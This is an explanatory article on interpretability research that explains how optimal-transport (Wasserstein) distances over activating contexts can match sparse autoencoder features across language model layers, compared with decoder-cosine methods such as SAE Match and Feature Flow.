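# Wasserstein and optimal-transport distances for matching interpretable features between model layers

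## What are features, why match them between layers, and what is a Wasserstein distance?

Feature matching is a task in interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally. A feature is an internal unit of a language model to which a person can usually attach a meaning, and matching it means finding the feature at another layer of the same model that plays the same role. Earlier methods compare features using a single vector for each. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) proposed describing each feature by the contexts in which it is active and comparing these descriptions with a Wasserstein distance. This distance comes from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to turn one arrangement of mass into another.

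### Hidden states and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has twelve layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier token positions, and a second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the existing vector, and researchers call the running sum across layers the residual stream.

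The hidden state $x^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that the model holds for one token position at layer $\ell$. In the smallest GPT-2, it has 768 numbers. The place in the layer where the vector is taken varies a little. Cao and colleagues use the residual stream for GPT-2 but the output of the MLP blocks for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model represents more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) starts from this hypothesis. If it is correct, the directions that represent different concepts cannot all be at right angles, and a single coordinate takes part in several unrelated concepts.

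A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to take such a vector apart. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder, which Cao and colleagues write as

$$a(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the hidden state $x$, with $d$ entries, into a much longer list $a(x)$ with $F$ entries. Each entry is the activation of one feature on that token. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the entries to zero. One common choice, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the largest values; another, JumpReLU, sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that the SAE has learned for that feature. Cao and colleagues require all activations to be zero or positive, which later allows them to treat activations as weights. (Balagansky and colleagues add the encoder bias after the multiplication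 instead of subtracting it before. The difference has no consequence here.)

The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state. If $d_i$ denotes column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the second formula becomes

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i,$$

a sum in which only the few active features contribute. The column $d_i$ is the feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The whole collection of $F$ features is often called a dictionary.

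Balagansky and colleagues describe a training loss that sums the reconstruction error and a penalty on the number of active features, $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2 + \lambda \|a(x)\|_0$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code. Neither term depends on what a feature means, so researchers work that out afterwards, usually by looking at the tokens on which the feature's activation is highest.

An SAE of this kind is trained on the hidden states of a single layer, so its dictionary describes only that layer. To cover a whole model, researchers train a separate SAE for each layer, but this doesn't show which features in one dictionary correspond to which in another.

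### What matching is for

A researcher could use such a table to follow a concept through the model. A feature that is active on legal language at layer 12 may have a near copy at layer 13, split into narrower features in later layers, or have no counterpart near the output.

Matching features is also useful for steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a feature's decoder vector to the hidden state while the model runs, pushing the output towards the feature's concept. To steer at several layers at once, the researcher must know which feature represents the concept in each layer's dictionary.

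Matching features between layers could also help researchers read feature circuits. A feature circuit is a graph whose nodes are features from many layers and whose edges estimate how strongly one feature influences another. Cao and colleagues point out that a circuit can contain hundreds of features, too many to inspect one at a time, so researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. A program could do this grouping if it had a usable distance between features of different layers.

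### Why it is hard

A feature's index is an arbitrary result of training. Swapping two rows of an SAE's encoder matrix, along with the corresponding thresholds (if any) and decoder columns, only reorders the terms of the sum in the decoder formula, so the reconstruction and the loss don't change. Feature 317 at layer 5 therefore has no particular connection to feature 317 at layer 6. Balagansky and colleagues checked this on Gemma 2 by pairing features of neighbouring layers by index, and found a high error between the paired weights in every part of the SAE.

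A second difficulty is that the two SAEs learned from different data. Even if the text was the same, the hidden states at layer 5 and layer 20 are different vectors with different distributions. Balagansky and colleagues found that the norm of the hidden states in Gemma 2 grows through the layers, and that the learned JumpReLU thresholds grow with it. An activation of 10 can therefore be strong at an early layer and weak at a late one. Directions can change too, because every block in between adds its own output. Cao and colleagues argue that this makes comparing decoder vectors unreliable when the layers are far apart.

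Every token position in a text has a hidden state at every layer, so we can take a context on which a layer-5 feature fires and look it up at layer 20. Cao and colleagues represent a feature by the contexts on which it fires most strongly, each weighted by its share of the activation. Each feature then becomes a weighted set of points, and comparing two features requires a distance between such sets.

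### Optimal transport

The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the original problem in 1781, asking how a worker with a shovel could turn one pile of sand into another of a given shape with the least effort. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) gives the modern version, which goes back to Leonid Kantorovich in 1942 and allows the sand from one spot to go to several destinations.

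An optimal transport problem is defined by two weighted sets of points and a ground cost for each pair. The first set has points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and the second has points $y_1, \dots, y_m$ with weights $q_1, \dots, q_m$. All weights are positive, and each set of weights sums to 1. The ground cost $C_{ij}$ is the number assigned to moving one unit of mass from $x_i$ to $y_j$, for instance the distance between the two points.

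A transport plan, also called a coupling, is a table of non-negative numbers $\pi_{ij}$, where $\pi_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from $x_i$ to $y_j$. The table must satisfy two sets of constraints. Row $i$ must sum to $p_i$, since exactly the mass at $x_i$ has to leave, and column $j$ must sum to $q_j$, since exactly that much has to arrive at $y_j$. The total cost of a plan is $\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}$, and the optimal transport problem is to find the plan that makes this sum as small as possible. When the ground cost is a distance between points, the minimum is the Wasserstein distance between the two weighted sets:

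$$W(p, q) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}.$$

An example with two points on each side can be solved by hand. Let the first set lie on a line at positions 0 and 4, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and the second at positions 1 and 6, with weights 0.4 and 0.6. The ground cost is the distance along the line. Write $t$ for the mass that goes from 0 to 1. The constraints then fix the rest of the table: $0.7 - t$ goes from 0 to 6, $0.4 - t$ goes from 4 to 1, and $t - 0.1$ goes from 4 to 6. No entry may be negative, so $t$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The total cost is

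$$1 \cdot t + 6(0.7 - t) + 3(0.4 - t) + 2(t - 0.1) = 5.2 - 6t.$$

It falls as $t$ rises, so the best choice is $t = 0.4$, with a total cost of 2.8. The worst choice, $t = 0.1$, costs 4.6. The optimal plan is:

| | to position 1 (receives 0.4) | to position 6 (receives 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| from position 0 (holds 0.7) | 0.4, at cost 1 per unit | 0.3, at cost 6 per unit |
| from position 4 (holds 0.3) | 0, at cost 3 per unit | 0.3, at cost 2 per unit |

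The mass at position 0 splits between two destinations, which Monge's formulation forbids. One cell is empty, which is also typical. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, notes that there is always an optimal plan with at most $n + m - 1$ non-zero entries, which is three here. With 100 points on each side, the table has 10,000 cells, and some optimal plan uses at most 199 of them.

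### Near misses and far misses

The total variation distance is a simpler way to compare two weighted sets, based on how much they overlap. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights at each point. The distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no point in common.

The two sets in the example share no point, so their total variation distance is 1. If the second set is shifted by 1,000, to positions 1,001 and 1,006, the total variation distance is still 1 because the sets still share no point, but the Wasserstein distance rises from 2.8 to 1,002.8. Peyré and Cuturi show that when each set has a single point, the Wasserstein distance equals the ground distance between the two points, so it shrinks to zero as they approach each other.

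This property is useful for comparing features. Suppose that one feature fires on sentences about Paris, a second on sentences about Lyon and a third on closing brackets in computer code, and that no two of them fire at the same token position. The number of shared positions is then zero for every pair, but a transport distance can place the Paris and Lyon features close together if the ground cost between their contexts is small.

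Total variation, a measure of overlap, is a special case of optimal transport in which moving a unit of mass costs the same over any distance. If the ground cost is 0 between a point and itself and 1 between any two different points, the optimal plan leaves all common mass in place and moves the rest at a cost of 1 per unit. The total cost is exactly the total variation distance. (Peyré and Cuturi state the result for weights on a common set of points without the factor of one half.)

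### When the result is a metric

A metric, or distance in the strict sense, is never negative, is zero between two objects only when they are identical, and is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Peyré and Cuturi prove that the Wasserstein distance is a metric whenever the ground cost is.

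Only the triangle inequality takes some work to prove. Take an optimal plan from A to B and another from B to C, and chain them: mass that the first plan moves to a point in B is then sent on to C in the proportions that the second plan uses for that point. This gives a valid plan from A to C whose transport cost is at most the sum of the costs of the two original plans. The optimal plan from A to C has a cost no higher than the chained plan's, so the same bound applies to it.

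Some ground costs are not metrics. Squared distance is a common example. Moving from position 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 2 costs 1 + 1 = 2, but moving directly from 0 to 2 costs 4, which breaks the triangle inequality. For squared distances, taking the square root of the minimum total cost restores the metric axioms and gives the 2-Wasserstein distance. When the ground cost is not a metric and no such correction has been made, the accurate name for the minimum is "transport cost".

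### The one-dimensional formula

On a line there is a shortcut that avoids the search for a plan. Let $F(s)$ be the share of the first set's mass at or to the left of position $s$, and $G(s)$ the same for the second set. These are the cumulative distribution functions, and

$$W = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F(s) - G(s)|\, ds,$$

the area between the two curves. The reason is that $|F(s) - G(s)|$ is the mass that has to cross position $s$ in one direction or the other, and every unit pays for each bit of line that it crosses. In the example the gap between the curves is 0.7 from 0 to 1, then 0.3 from 1 to 4, then 0.6 from 4 to 6. The area is 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.8, the same as before.

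Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where points have no left-to-right order and the shortcut fails.

### The Sinkhorn algorithm

The minimisation is a linear program that generally has to be solved numerically. Exact solvers exist, but their running time grows quickly with the number of points, and feature matching requires solving a separate transport problem for each pair of features. The usual remedy is to subtract from the total cost a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the plan's entropy, which is larger when the mass is more spread out. The best plan then has the form $\pi_{ij} = u_i\, e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\, v_j$, with one unknown factor per row and one per column. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds these factors by rescaling the rows to have the right sums, which changes the column sums, then rescaling the columns, and repeating until both are right to within a tolerance.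 Each round consists of multiplying a matrix by a vector, which graphics processors do very fast.

The resulting plan is slightly blurred. In the example above, the plan for $\varepsilon = 1$ has a cost of 2.81 and the plan for $\varepsilon = 3$ has a cost of 3.03, against the true minimum of 2.8. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the plan approaches the product of the weights, $\pi_{ij} = p_i q_j$, which has a cost of 3.52. When $\varepsilon$ is very small, the algorithm converges more slowly, and Peyré and Cuturi warn that some of the exponentials can become too small for the computer to store, so that the rescaling ends in a division by zero. Working with logarithms partly fixes this. Cao and colleagues compute their feature distances with the Sinkhorn algorithm. *Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, to align the activations of language models with different architectures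 in order to merge their weights.

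## Why not compare the features' decoder vectors?

Every feature already has its own decoder vector. When the hidden states of two layers have the same number of dimensions, a researcher can compare these vectors directly, without running the model on any text. Two published methods, SAE Match and Feature Flow, do this. They often work well between neighbouring layers, so the extra computation for a transport distance needs a justification.

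### SAE Match: one partner for every feature

Balagansky and colleagues, who proposed SAE Match, pair each feature at layer A with exactly one feature at layer B. They choose the pairing $m$ that makes the total squared difference between partners as small as possible:

$$\min_{m} \sum_i \big\| d_i^{(A)} - d_{m(i)}^{(B)} \big\|^2 .$$

Each term expands to $\|d_i^{(A)}\|^2 + \|d_{m(i)}^{(B)}\|^2 - 2\, d_i^{(A)} \cdot d_{m(i)}^{(B)}$. The squared lengths add up to the same total for every pairing, so the best pairing has the largest sum of inner products. This is a linear assignment problem, and standard solvers find the exact optimum.

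For vectors of length 1, the inner product is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has a cosine of 0.85 with B1 and 0.2 with B2. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.1, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65. The higher total therefore pairs A1 with B2, even though A1 is closer to B1, because A2 has a much lower cosine with B2 than with B1.

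Balagansky and colleagues usually include the encoder weights in the sum too. In their tests, using only the decoder vectors worked about as well, but using only the encoder weights matched features poorly.

### Folding the thresholds into the weights

The decoder vectors in Gemma 2 keep similar lengths through the layers, so they don't reflect the growth of the hidden states and thresholds. To correct for it, Balagansky and colleagues fold each threshold into the weights before matching. For a feature with threshold $\theta_i$, encoder row $e_i$ and encoder bias $b_i$, they substitute

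$$e_i \to \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i \to \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i \to \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \theta_i \to 1.$$

Folding divides the activation by $\theta_i$ and multiplies the decoder vector by $\theta_i$, so the SAE's output stays the same. The folded vector $\theta_i d_i$ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when its activation just reaches the threshold. If the original decoder vectors have length 1, the inner product of two folded vectors is $\theta_i \theta_j$ times their cosine similarity. Features with high thresholds therefore count for more in the assignment, which tends to pair them with each other.

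In the Gemma 2 experiments, a language model judge rated the matches higher with folding than without it. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier work, reports less benefit. When the team matched layers 14 and 15, folding hardly changed the pairing unless the calculation included the encoder biases. Folding did help when they passed activations from one dictionary to the other, because the two dictionaries work on different scales. The benefit for matching therefore looks uncertain, though the follow-up doesn't refute the earlier result, since it tested a single pair of layers and used a different measure of quality.

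### What SAE Match found in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 features each, one for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. They had GPT-4o mini compare short descriptions of matched features from the website Neuronpedia and label their meanings the same, possibly similar or different. Each experiment involved about 1,600 of these judgements, covering 100 chains of matched features across 16 layers. They also ran Gemma on 100 texts from each of three datasets (web pages, Wikipedia articles and code).

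Pairs with a small squared error tended to have similar descriptions, as the method requires. But the judge labelled almost no pairs "same" before layer 10, and the share rose only after that. Matched features in the early layers still fired together some of the time, so the pairings there weren't random. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame uneven sparsity. The SAEs for layers 2, 3 and 4 average 141, 59 and 125 active features per token, while those for layers 5 to 24 all average between 68 and 83. They also suspect that early features respond to several unrelated things, which a short description captures badly.

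In another test they skipped a layer. They computed the features at layer $t$, renumbered them according to the matching, and used the decoder of layer $t+1$ to build the next hidden state. From layer 10 onwards the model's prediction loss rose only slightly. This is weaker evidence for the matching than it seems, because neighbouring hidden states are so similar that skipping a layer does limited damage anyway. In a separate comparison on layers 20 and 21, the loss was lower when they used the earlier layer's SAE reconstruction as the next hidden state, with no matching.

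### Feature Flow: where does a feature come from?

Laptev and colleagues drop the one-to-one requirement, so several target features can share the same match. Their method, Feature Flow, matches each target feature to the feature in the other dictionary whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own.

They apply this rule within a layer to find where a feature originated. For a feature of the residual stream at the end of the layer, they look for its best match in the residual stream before the layer, in the attention block's output and in the MLP's output. The cosines of these three matches suggest one of four possible origins, with cut-offs for "high" and "low" that vary by layer.

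| Best cosine in the previous residual stream | Best cosine in the MLP or attention output | Suggested history |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | the feature passed through unchanged |
| high | high | the layer modified an existing feature |
| low | high | the layer created the feature |
| low | low | cosine similarity gives no explanation |

In one example, Laptev and colleagues trace a particle-physics feature of Gemma 2 2B back from layer 24. At layer 7, its ancestor has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with the best match in the previous residual stream. At layer 17, the similarities are 0.79 with an MLP feature about gauge theories and 0.48 with the residual stream match. They conclude that the MLP added new content at both layers, first about measurement and later about theory.

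To test whether such links are causal, they subtracted the matched predecessor's contribution from the hidden state and checked whether the target feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked more often than removing a random one of the five closest, so the ranking by cosine carries some causal information, but it is incomplete. Switching a target off usually required removing all of its predecessors at once. In a separate count over four datasets, the most common group was active features with no active predecessor among the three matches.

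In a more practical test, Laptev and colleagues used matched features to steer a model's output. They started from ten physics features, followed their matches through the layers and weakened the whole set while the model wrote about theoretical physics. This suppressed the topic better than weakening only the original ten. Strengthening related features at many layers also made a chosen topic more prominent, but sometimes made the text less coherent.

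### Why it works between neighbours

Both methods need only the SAE weights. For two dictionaries of 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, a graphics processor can compute all 268 million cosines in less than a second with a single matrix product. A one-to-one assignment takes longer, perhaps for little gain. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the two methods on SAEs trained from different random starting points and found that the sets of matched features overlapped almost completely, with an intersection-over-union of 0.978.

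The methods also have a sound basis in the architecture. The residual stream is a running sum, so a direction written at one layer is still present at the next unless something cancels it. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2025) found that, among six Pythia models, the larger ones had higher cosine similarity between hidden states at adjacent layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that a feature from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B had close matches in adjacent layers, and that its decoder vector steered the model about as strongly when added at earlier layers.

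But a shared basis doesn't guarantee that every feature has a partner. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) compared activations in GPT-2 over 10 million tokens and counted a feature as passed on if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of some feature at the next layer. One feature for panic and fear passed this test repeatedly through the first layers, but more than half of all features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did so in the later layers. A lower threshold would count more features as passed on. Still, SAE Match assigns a partner to every feature, including those that have vanished or split into several narrower ones.

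### What changes over many layers

Cao and colleagues object that decoder vectors fitted to different distributions may not be comparable. The problem is clearest in an extreme two-dimensional case. If the layers in between rotate every hidden state by 90 degrees, features with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the first layer have vectors (0, 1) and (−1, 0) at the second. Each feature still fires on the same contexts, but the first-layer vector of the second feature has a cosine of 1 with the wrong partner and 0 with the right one.

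Real layers also change features' directions, though less drastically. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one set of features for many layers, with a separate decoder vector for each feature at each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one on an 18-layer model. Most features' directions were far more similar across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where the feature remained strong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks relay many features with the same content but in a different direction. A method that relies on direction alone would gradually become worse at matching such features. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity of decoder vectors and similarity of activations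 can disagree completely.

Features in neighbouring layers can also have strong causal links even when their decoder vectors have low cosine similarity. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied triples consisting of a feature in the residual stream, a feature in the next MLP's output and a later feature that the two might jointly produce. In Pythia-160M, they removed the MLP feature's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the later feature changed by at least two standard deviations. Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 met this threshold. In 88.0% of these, neither earlier feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one. The figure was 53.6% in a partial check on Gemma-3-4B.

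A high cosine is good evidence of a link, though a low cosine does little to rule one out. When the MLP feature's cosine with the later feature was at least 0.7, the effect was strong in 70.2% of triples, compared with 14.5% overall. Missing links with low cosines is a bigger problem when using Feature Flow to trace causes than when using decoder vectors to find counterparts, because one feature can help produce another without having the same meaning.

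It also matters which activations the SAEs are trained on. For Gemma-2-2B, Cao and colleagues used MLP outputs, which don't carry over from one layer to the next as the residual stream does, so the main reason to expect similar directions at neighbouring layers is much weaker. This may help explain why cosine matching on neighbouring layers came within two percentage points of transport on GPT-2's residual stream but trailed it by 38 points on Gemma.

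### Long chains of short steps

If matching works best between neighbouring layers, a natural way to match features in distant layers is to match each layer to the next and follow the chain. SAE Match does this by composing pairings. For example, if feature 12 matches feature 80 in the next layer, and feature 80 matches feature 5 in the layer after that, then feature 12 is matched to feature 5. Feature Flow builds its long-range graphs the same way.

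The drawback is that errors multiply. Suppose that each step finds the right partner 90% of the time, that errors are independent and that a later error never cancels an earlier one. After ten steps the share of correct chains is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

With 99% accuracy per step, about 90% of the chains would be fully correct. Assuming that errors are independent is probably too pessimistic, since a feature with a near copy at every layer is easy to match each time. If all the errors fell on the same tenth of the features, 90% of the chains would be fully correct.

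Measured match quality clearly falls as the distance between layers grows. Balagansky and colleagues started from layers 10, 12 and 20 and found that matched features remained noticeably similar for about five layers. Composed pairings did well over short distances but did worse than pairings computed directly between the two layers over longer ones. Cao and colleagues saw the same on GPT-2 between layers 5 and 11, where an LLM judge accepted 20.0% of direct cosine matches and 7.8% of composed ones. On Gemma-2-2B between layers 12 and 25, however, direct and composed cosine matching scored about the same (10.0% and 9.4%), and composing raised the score of SAE Match from 6.6% to 11.2%.

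Chains do record the steps between two layers, which a direct match does not. Laptev and colleagues traced a layer-12 feature for mentions of London back to earlier features about fashion. Other researchers had already noticed that steering strongly with this feature produced text about fashion and exhibitions, which supports the link. Without such evidence, a change of meaning along a chain could just as well come from one wrong match.

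## How is the transport distance between two features computed?

To compare two features, Cao and colleagues run the model over a corpus and record both layers' hidden states and feature activations at every token position. For Gemma-2-2B they used 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 1.28 million positions, from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For GPT-2 they used 1,000 sequences, or 128,000 positions.

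### From activations to a weighted set of points

Let $a_i(t)$ be the activation of feature $i$ at token position $t$. The method first selects the $K$ positions where this activation is highest. Call this set $I_i$. Cao and colleagues set $K = 500$ in their main experiments. Each selected position then gets a weight, its share of the total activation:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{a_i(t)}{\sum_{s \in I_i} a_i(s)}.$$

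Finally, each position $t$ becomes a point $z_t$ in the reference space, a vector space that both features share. If $\delta_z$ denotes one unit of mass at the point $z$, the feature distribution is

$$\mu_i = \sum_{t \in I_i} w_{i,t}\, \delta_{z_t}.$$

For example, suppose a target feature $i$ has activations 6, 3 and 1 at three positions, located at 0, 1 and 4 on a line. The activations sum to 10, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A source feature $j$ has equal activations at two positions, 0 and 1, so each has weight 0.5. Another source feature, $k$, has all its mass at 0.7.

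With $K$ fixed at 500, the share of a feature's active positions that the distribution covers depends on the size of the corpus. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens is active at 1,280 positions in the GPT-2 corpus, and the top 500 are 39% of them. In the Gemma corpus it is active at 12,800 positions, and the top 500 are only 4%. A rare feature may have fewer than 500 active positions, in which case the rest of the 500 have zero weight and don't affect the result. For their matching tests, Cao and colleagues required at least 30 active positions per feature.

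### One space for both layers

For a target feature at layer A, the natural point to use is the layer-A hidden state at the position where the feature fired. The source feature fired at layer B, where the hidden states have different coordinates. Comparing the two layers' states directly would have the same problem as comparing decoder vectors, because a rotation between the layers would put even a perfect copy of a feature far from the original.

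Cao and colleagues link the layers by token position. Suppose a source feature at layer 12 fires at position 7,041 of the corpus, and the target feature is at layer 13. The source feature's point is then the model's layer-13 hidden state at position 7,041. The source feature's activations still determine which positions to include and their weights, but the coordinates come from the target layer. In symbols, $z_t = x_t^{(A)}$ for both features.

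Looking up the recorded vector avoids the need for a learned map between the layers. A linear map fitted from layer-B states to layer-A states would add errors of its own. Even a more flexible map could not be exact if it worked on one position at a time, because attention between the two layers brings in information from earlier positions. The lookup also works when the layers have different numbers of dimensions, and it takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the states of every layer whenever it processes a text.

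Any layer could serve as the reference space as long as all the points come from it. Using the target layer leaves the target's points unchanged. It also keeps distances comparable when a researcher searches several source layers for the same target, since every candidate is measured in the same space. Using the source layer could produce a different match.

The choice affects what counts as close, because two contexts are near each other only if the target layer represents them similarly. In the cross-layer tests by Cao and colleagues, the target layer is always the later of the two. When they match the first and last layers of Gemma, for example, the vectors from layer 25 stand for the contexts of a layer-0 feature. If two contexts differ at layer 0 but have nearly the same vector at layer 25, moving mass between them costs almost nothing. (To group the features of a circuit, which come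 from many layers, they use the concatenated hidden states of all layers as the reference space.)

### The cost matrix and the nearest source

The next step is to compute the ground cost between every selected position $p$ of the target and every selected position $q$ of the source. Cao and colleagues use the Euclidean distance,

$$C_{pq} = \| z_p - z_q \|_2 .$$

With 500 positions on each side, the matrix has 250,000 entries. If the same position appears on both sides, the entry pairing it with itself is 0, and mass can stay there without adding to the distance.

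The two features' weights give the row and column sums of the transport plan $\pi$, and the match $M(i)$ is the source feature with the smallest Wasserstein distance $D(i,j)$:

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} C_{pq}\, \pi_{pq}, \qquad M(i) = \arg\min_j D(i,j).$$

Several target features can match the same source feature, as in Feature Flow. The rule always returns a source feature, even if none is close to the target.

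In the example, the best plan from $i$ to $j$ is:

| | to point 0 (receives 0.5) | to point 1 (receives 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| from point 0 (holds 0.6) | 0.5, at cost 0 per unit | 0.1, at cost 1 per unit |
| from point 1 (holds 0.3) | 0, at cost 1 per unit | 0.3, at cost 0 per unit |
| from point 4 (holds 0.1) | 0, at cost 4 per unit | 0.1, at cost 3 per unit |

Most of the mass stays in place, and the total cost is $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 3 = 0.4$. For $k$, the only possible plan moves all the mass to 0.7, at a total cost of $0.6 \cdot 0.7 + 0.3 \cdot 0.3 + 0.1 \cdot 3.3 = 0.84$. The match is therefore $j$, which has the lower cost.

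Cao and colleagues' distances are approximate because they use the Sinkhorn algorithm. Cuturi (2013) introduced this way of computing transport distances to machine learning in *Sinkhorn Distances*. The blurred plan still satisfies the constraints, so the distance it gives is never below the exact one. In Cuturi's test on images of handwritten digits, the approximate distance stayed about 10% above the exact one even with weak blurring.

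The size of this error differs between candidates. As the blurring increases in the example, the cost for $j$ rises from 0.4 towards 0.8, while the cost for $k$ stays at 0.84 because only one plan is possible. $j$ remains the match at any level of blurring, but its lead shrinks from 0.44 towards 0.04. If the initial lead were smaller, a source whose mass is spread over many points could lose to one whose mass is concentrated.

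### Texts and words as distributions

*From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) had already applied the same construction to documents, in a measure called the Word Mover's Distance. It treats a document as a weighted set of words. Each word's weight is its frequency in the document, and its point is its word2vec embedding, a vector learned from how words occur together. In the paper's example, a sentence about the President greeting the press in Chicago has a distance of 1.07 from one about Obama speaking to the media in Illinois, and 1.63 from one about a band playing in Japan. Once very common words are removed, the first sentence shares no words with either of the others, so comparing word counts can't show which is closer.

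In *Context Mover's Distance & Barycenters*, Singh, Hug and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to single words. They represent a word by the contexts in which it occurs, because one vector can't keep several senses apart. This is the closest precedent for the feature distribution. For simplicity, their contexts are neighbouring words, weighted by how strongly they are associated with the word. Cao and colleagues use individual token positions instead, so the same word can map to different points in different sentences.

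Singh and colleagues also considered keeping only the top $K$ contexts of each word, as Cao and colleagues do for features. They decided against it because each word would have its own set of points, which would prevent them from processing many pairs in one batch. Instead, they grouped the contexts into clusters and used the same cluster centres for every word.

Later work suggests that transport may add less than first reported. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2021), in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, found that the original comparison had not adjusted the baselines' word counts for document length. With that correction, TF-IDF, which weights word counts by how rare each word is, classified documents better than the Word Mover's Distance on five of eight datasets. They also found that in high-dimensional spaces the distance takes values similar to those of a simple measure of word overlap.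 If hidden states behave the same way, the distance between two features would mostly reflect how many token positions they share. The study used 300-dimensional word vectors that don't depend on context, so the finding may not carry over to hidden states.

### A shortlist of nearest centroids

Solving a transport problem for every source feature would be slow, so Cao and colleagues first narrow down the candidates. They compute the centroid of each feature distribution,

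$$\bar z_i = \sum_{t \in I_i} w_{i,t}\, z_t ,$$

and keep only the source features whose centroids are closest to the target's. They then compute transport distances for this shortlist and discard all other sources. Their description of the experimental setup gives a shortlist of 25 candidates. The pseudocode gives 50, with a note that the number is arbitrary.

The procedure also comes from document retrieval. *Using Centroids of Word Embeddings and Word Mover's Distance* (2016) describes a search system for biomedical questions that retrieves the documents whose centroids are nearest to the question's and can then rerank them with an approximate Word Mover's Distance.

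Centroids can rank candidates differently from transport. In the example, the centroid of $i$ is $0.6 \cdot 0 + 0.3 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 4 = 0.7$, which is where $k$ has its mass. The centroid of $j$ is 0.5.

| Source | Centroid distance from $i$ | Transport distance from $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| $j$ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $k$ | 0 | 0.84 |

A shortlist of one would keep $k$ and drop $j$, even though $j$ has its mass at the two points that hold 90% of the target's mass. This is because the distant point at 4 shifts the target's centroid away from those two points.

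#### Why the centroid distance is a lower bound

In both rows of the table, the centroid distance is smaller than the transport distance. Kusner and colleagues show that, with a Euclidean ground cost, it can never be larger. Take any valid plan $\pi$ between features $i$ and $j$. Its rows sum to the target's weights and its columns to the source's weights, so both centroids can be written as sums over the plan:

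$$\bar z_i - \bar z_j = \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, z_p - \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, z_q = \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, (z_p - z_q).$$

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. Since no $\pi_{pq}$ is negative,

$$\| \bar z_i - \bar z_j \|_2 \;\le\; \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, \| z_p - z_q \|_2 .$$

The right-hand side is the total cost of the plan. The inequality holds for every valid plan, including the optimal one, so $\| \bar z_i - \bar z_j \|_2 \le D(i,j)$.

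The two sides are equal when all the mass moves in the same direction. They can be far apart when movements in opposite directions cancel out in the average. For $k$, mass moves right from 0 and left from 1 and 4, and the centroid doesn't move.

Cao and colleagues write their algorithm for a general ground cost, but the bound can fail when that cost is 1 minus the cosine similarity (the cosine cost). Suppose one feature has half its mass at (1, 0) and half at (0, 100), and another has half at (100, 0) and half at (0, 1). Each point has a partner in the same direction in the other feature, so the transport cost is 0. But the centroids, (0.5, 50) and (50, 0.5), are almost at right angles, and the cosine cost between them is 0.98.

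#### Exact pruning

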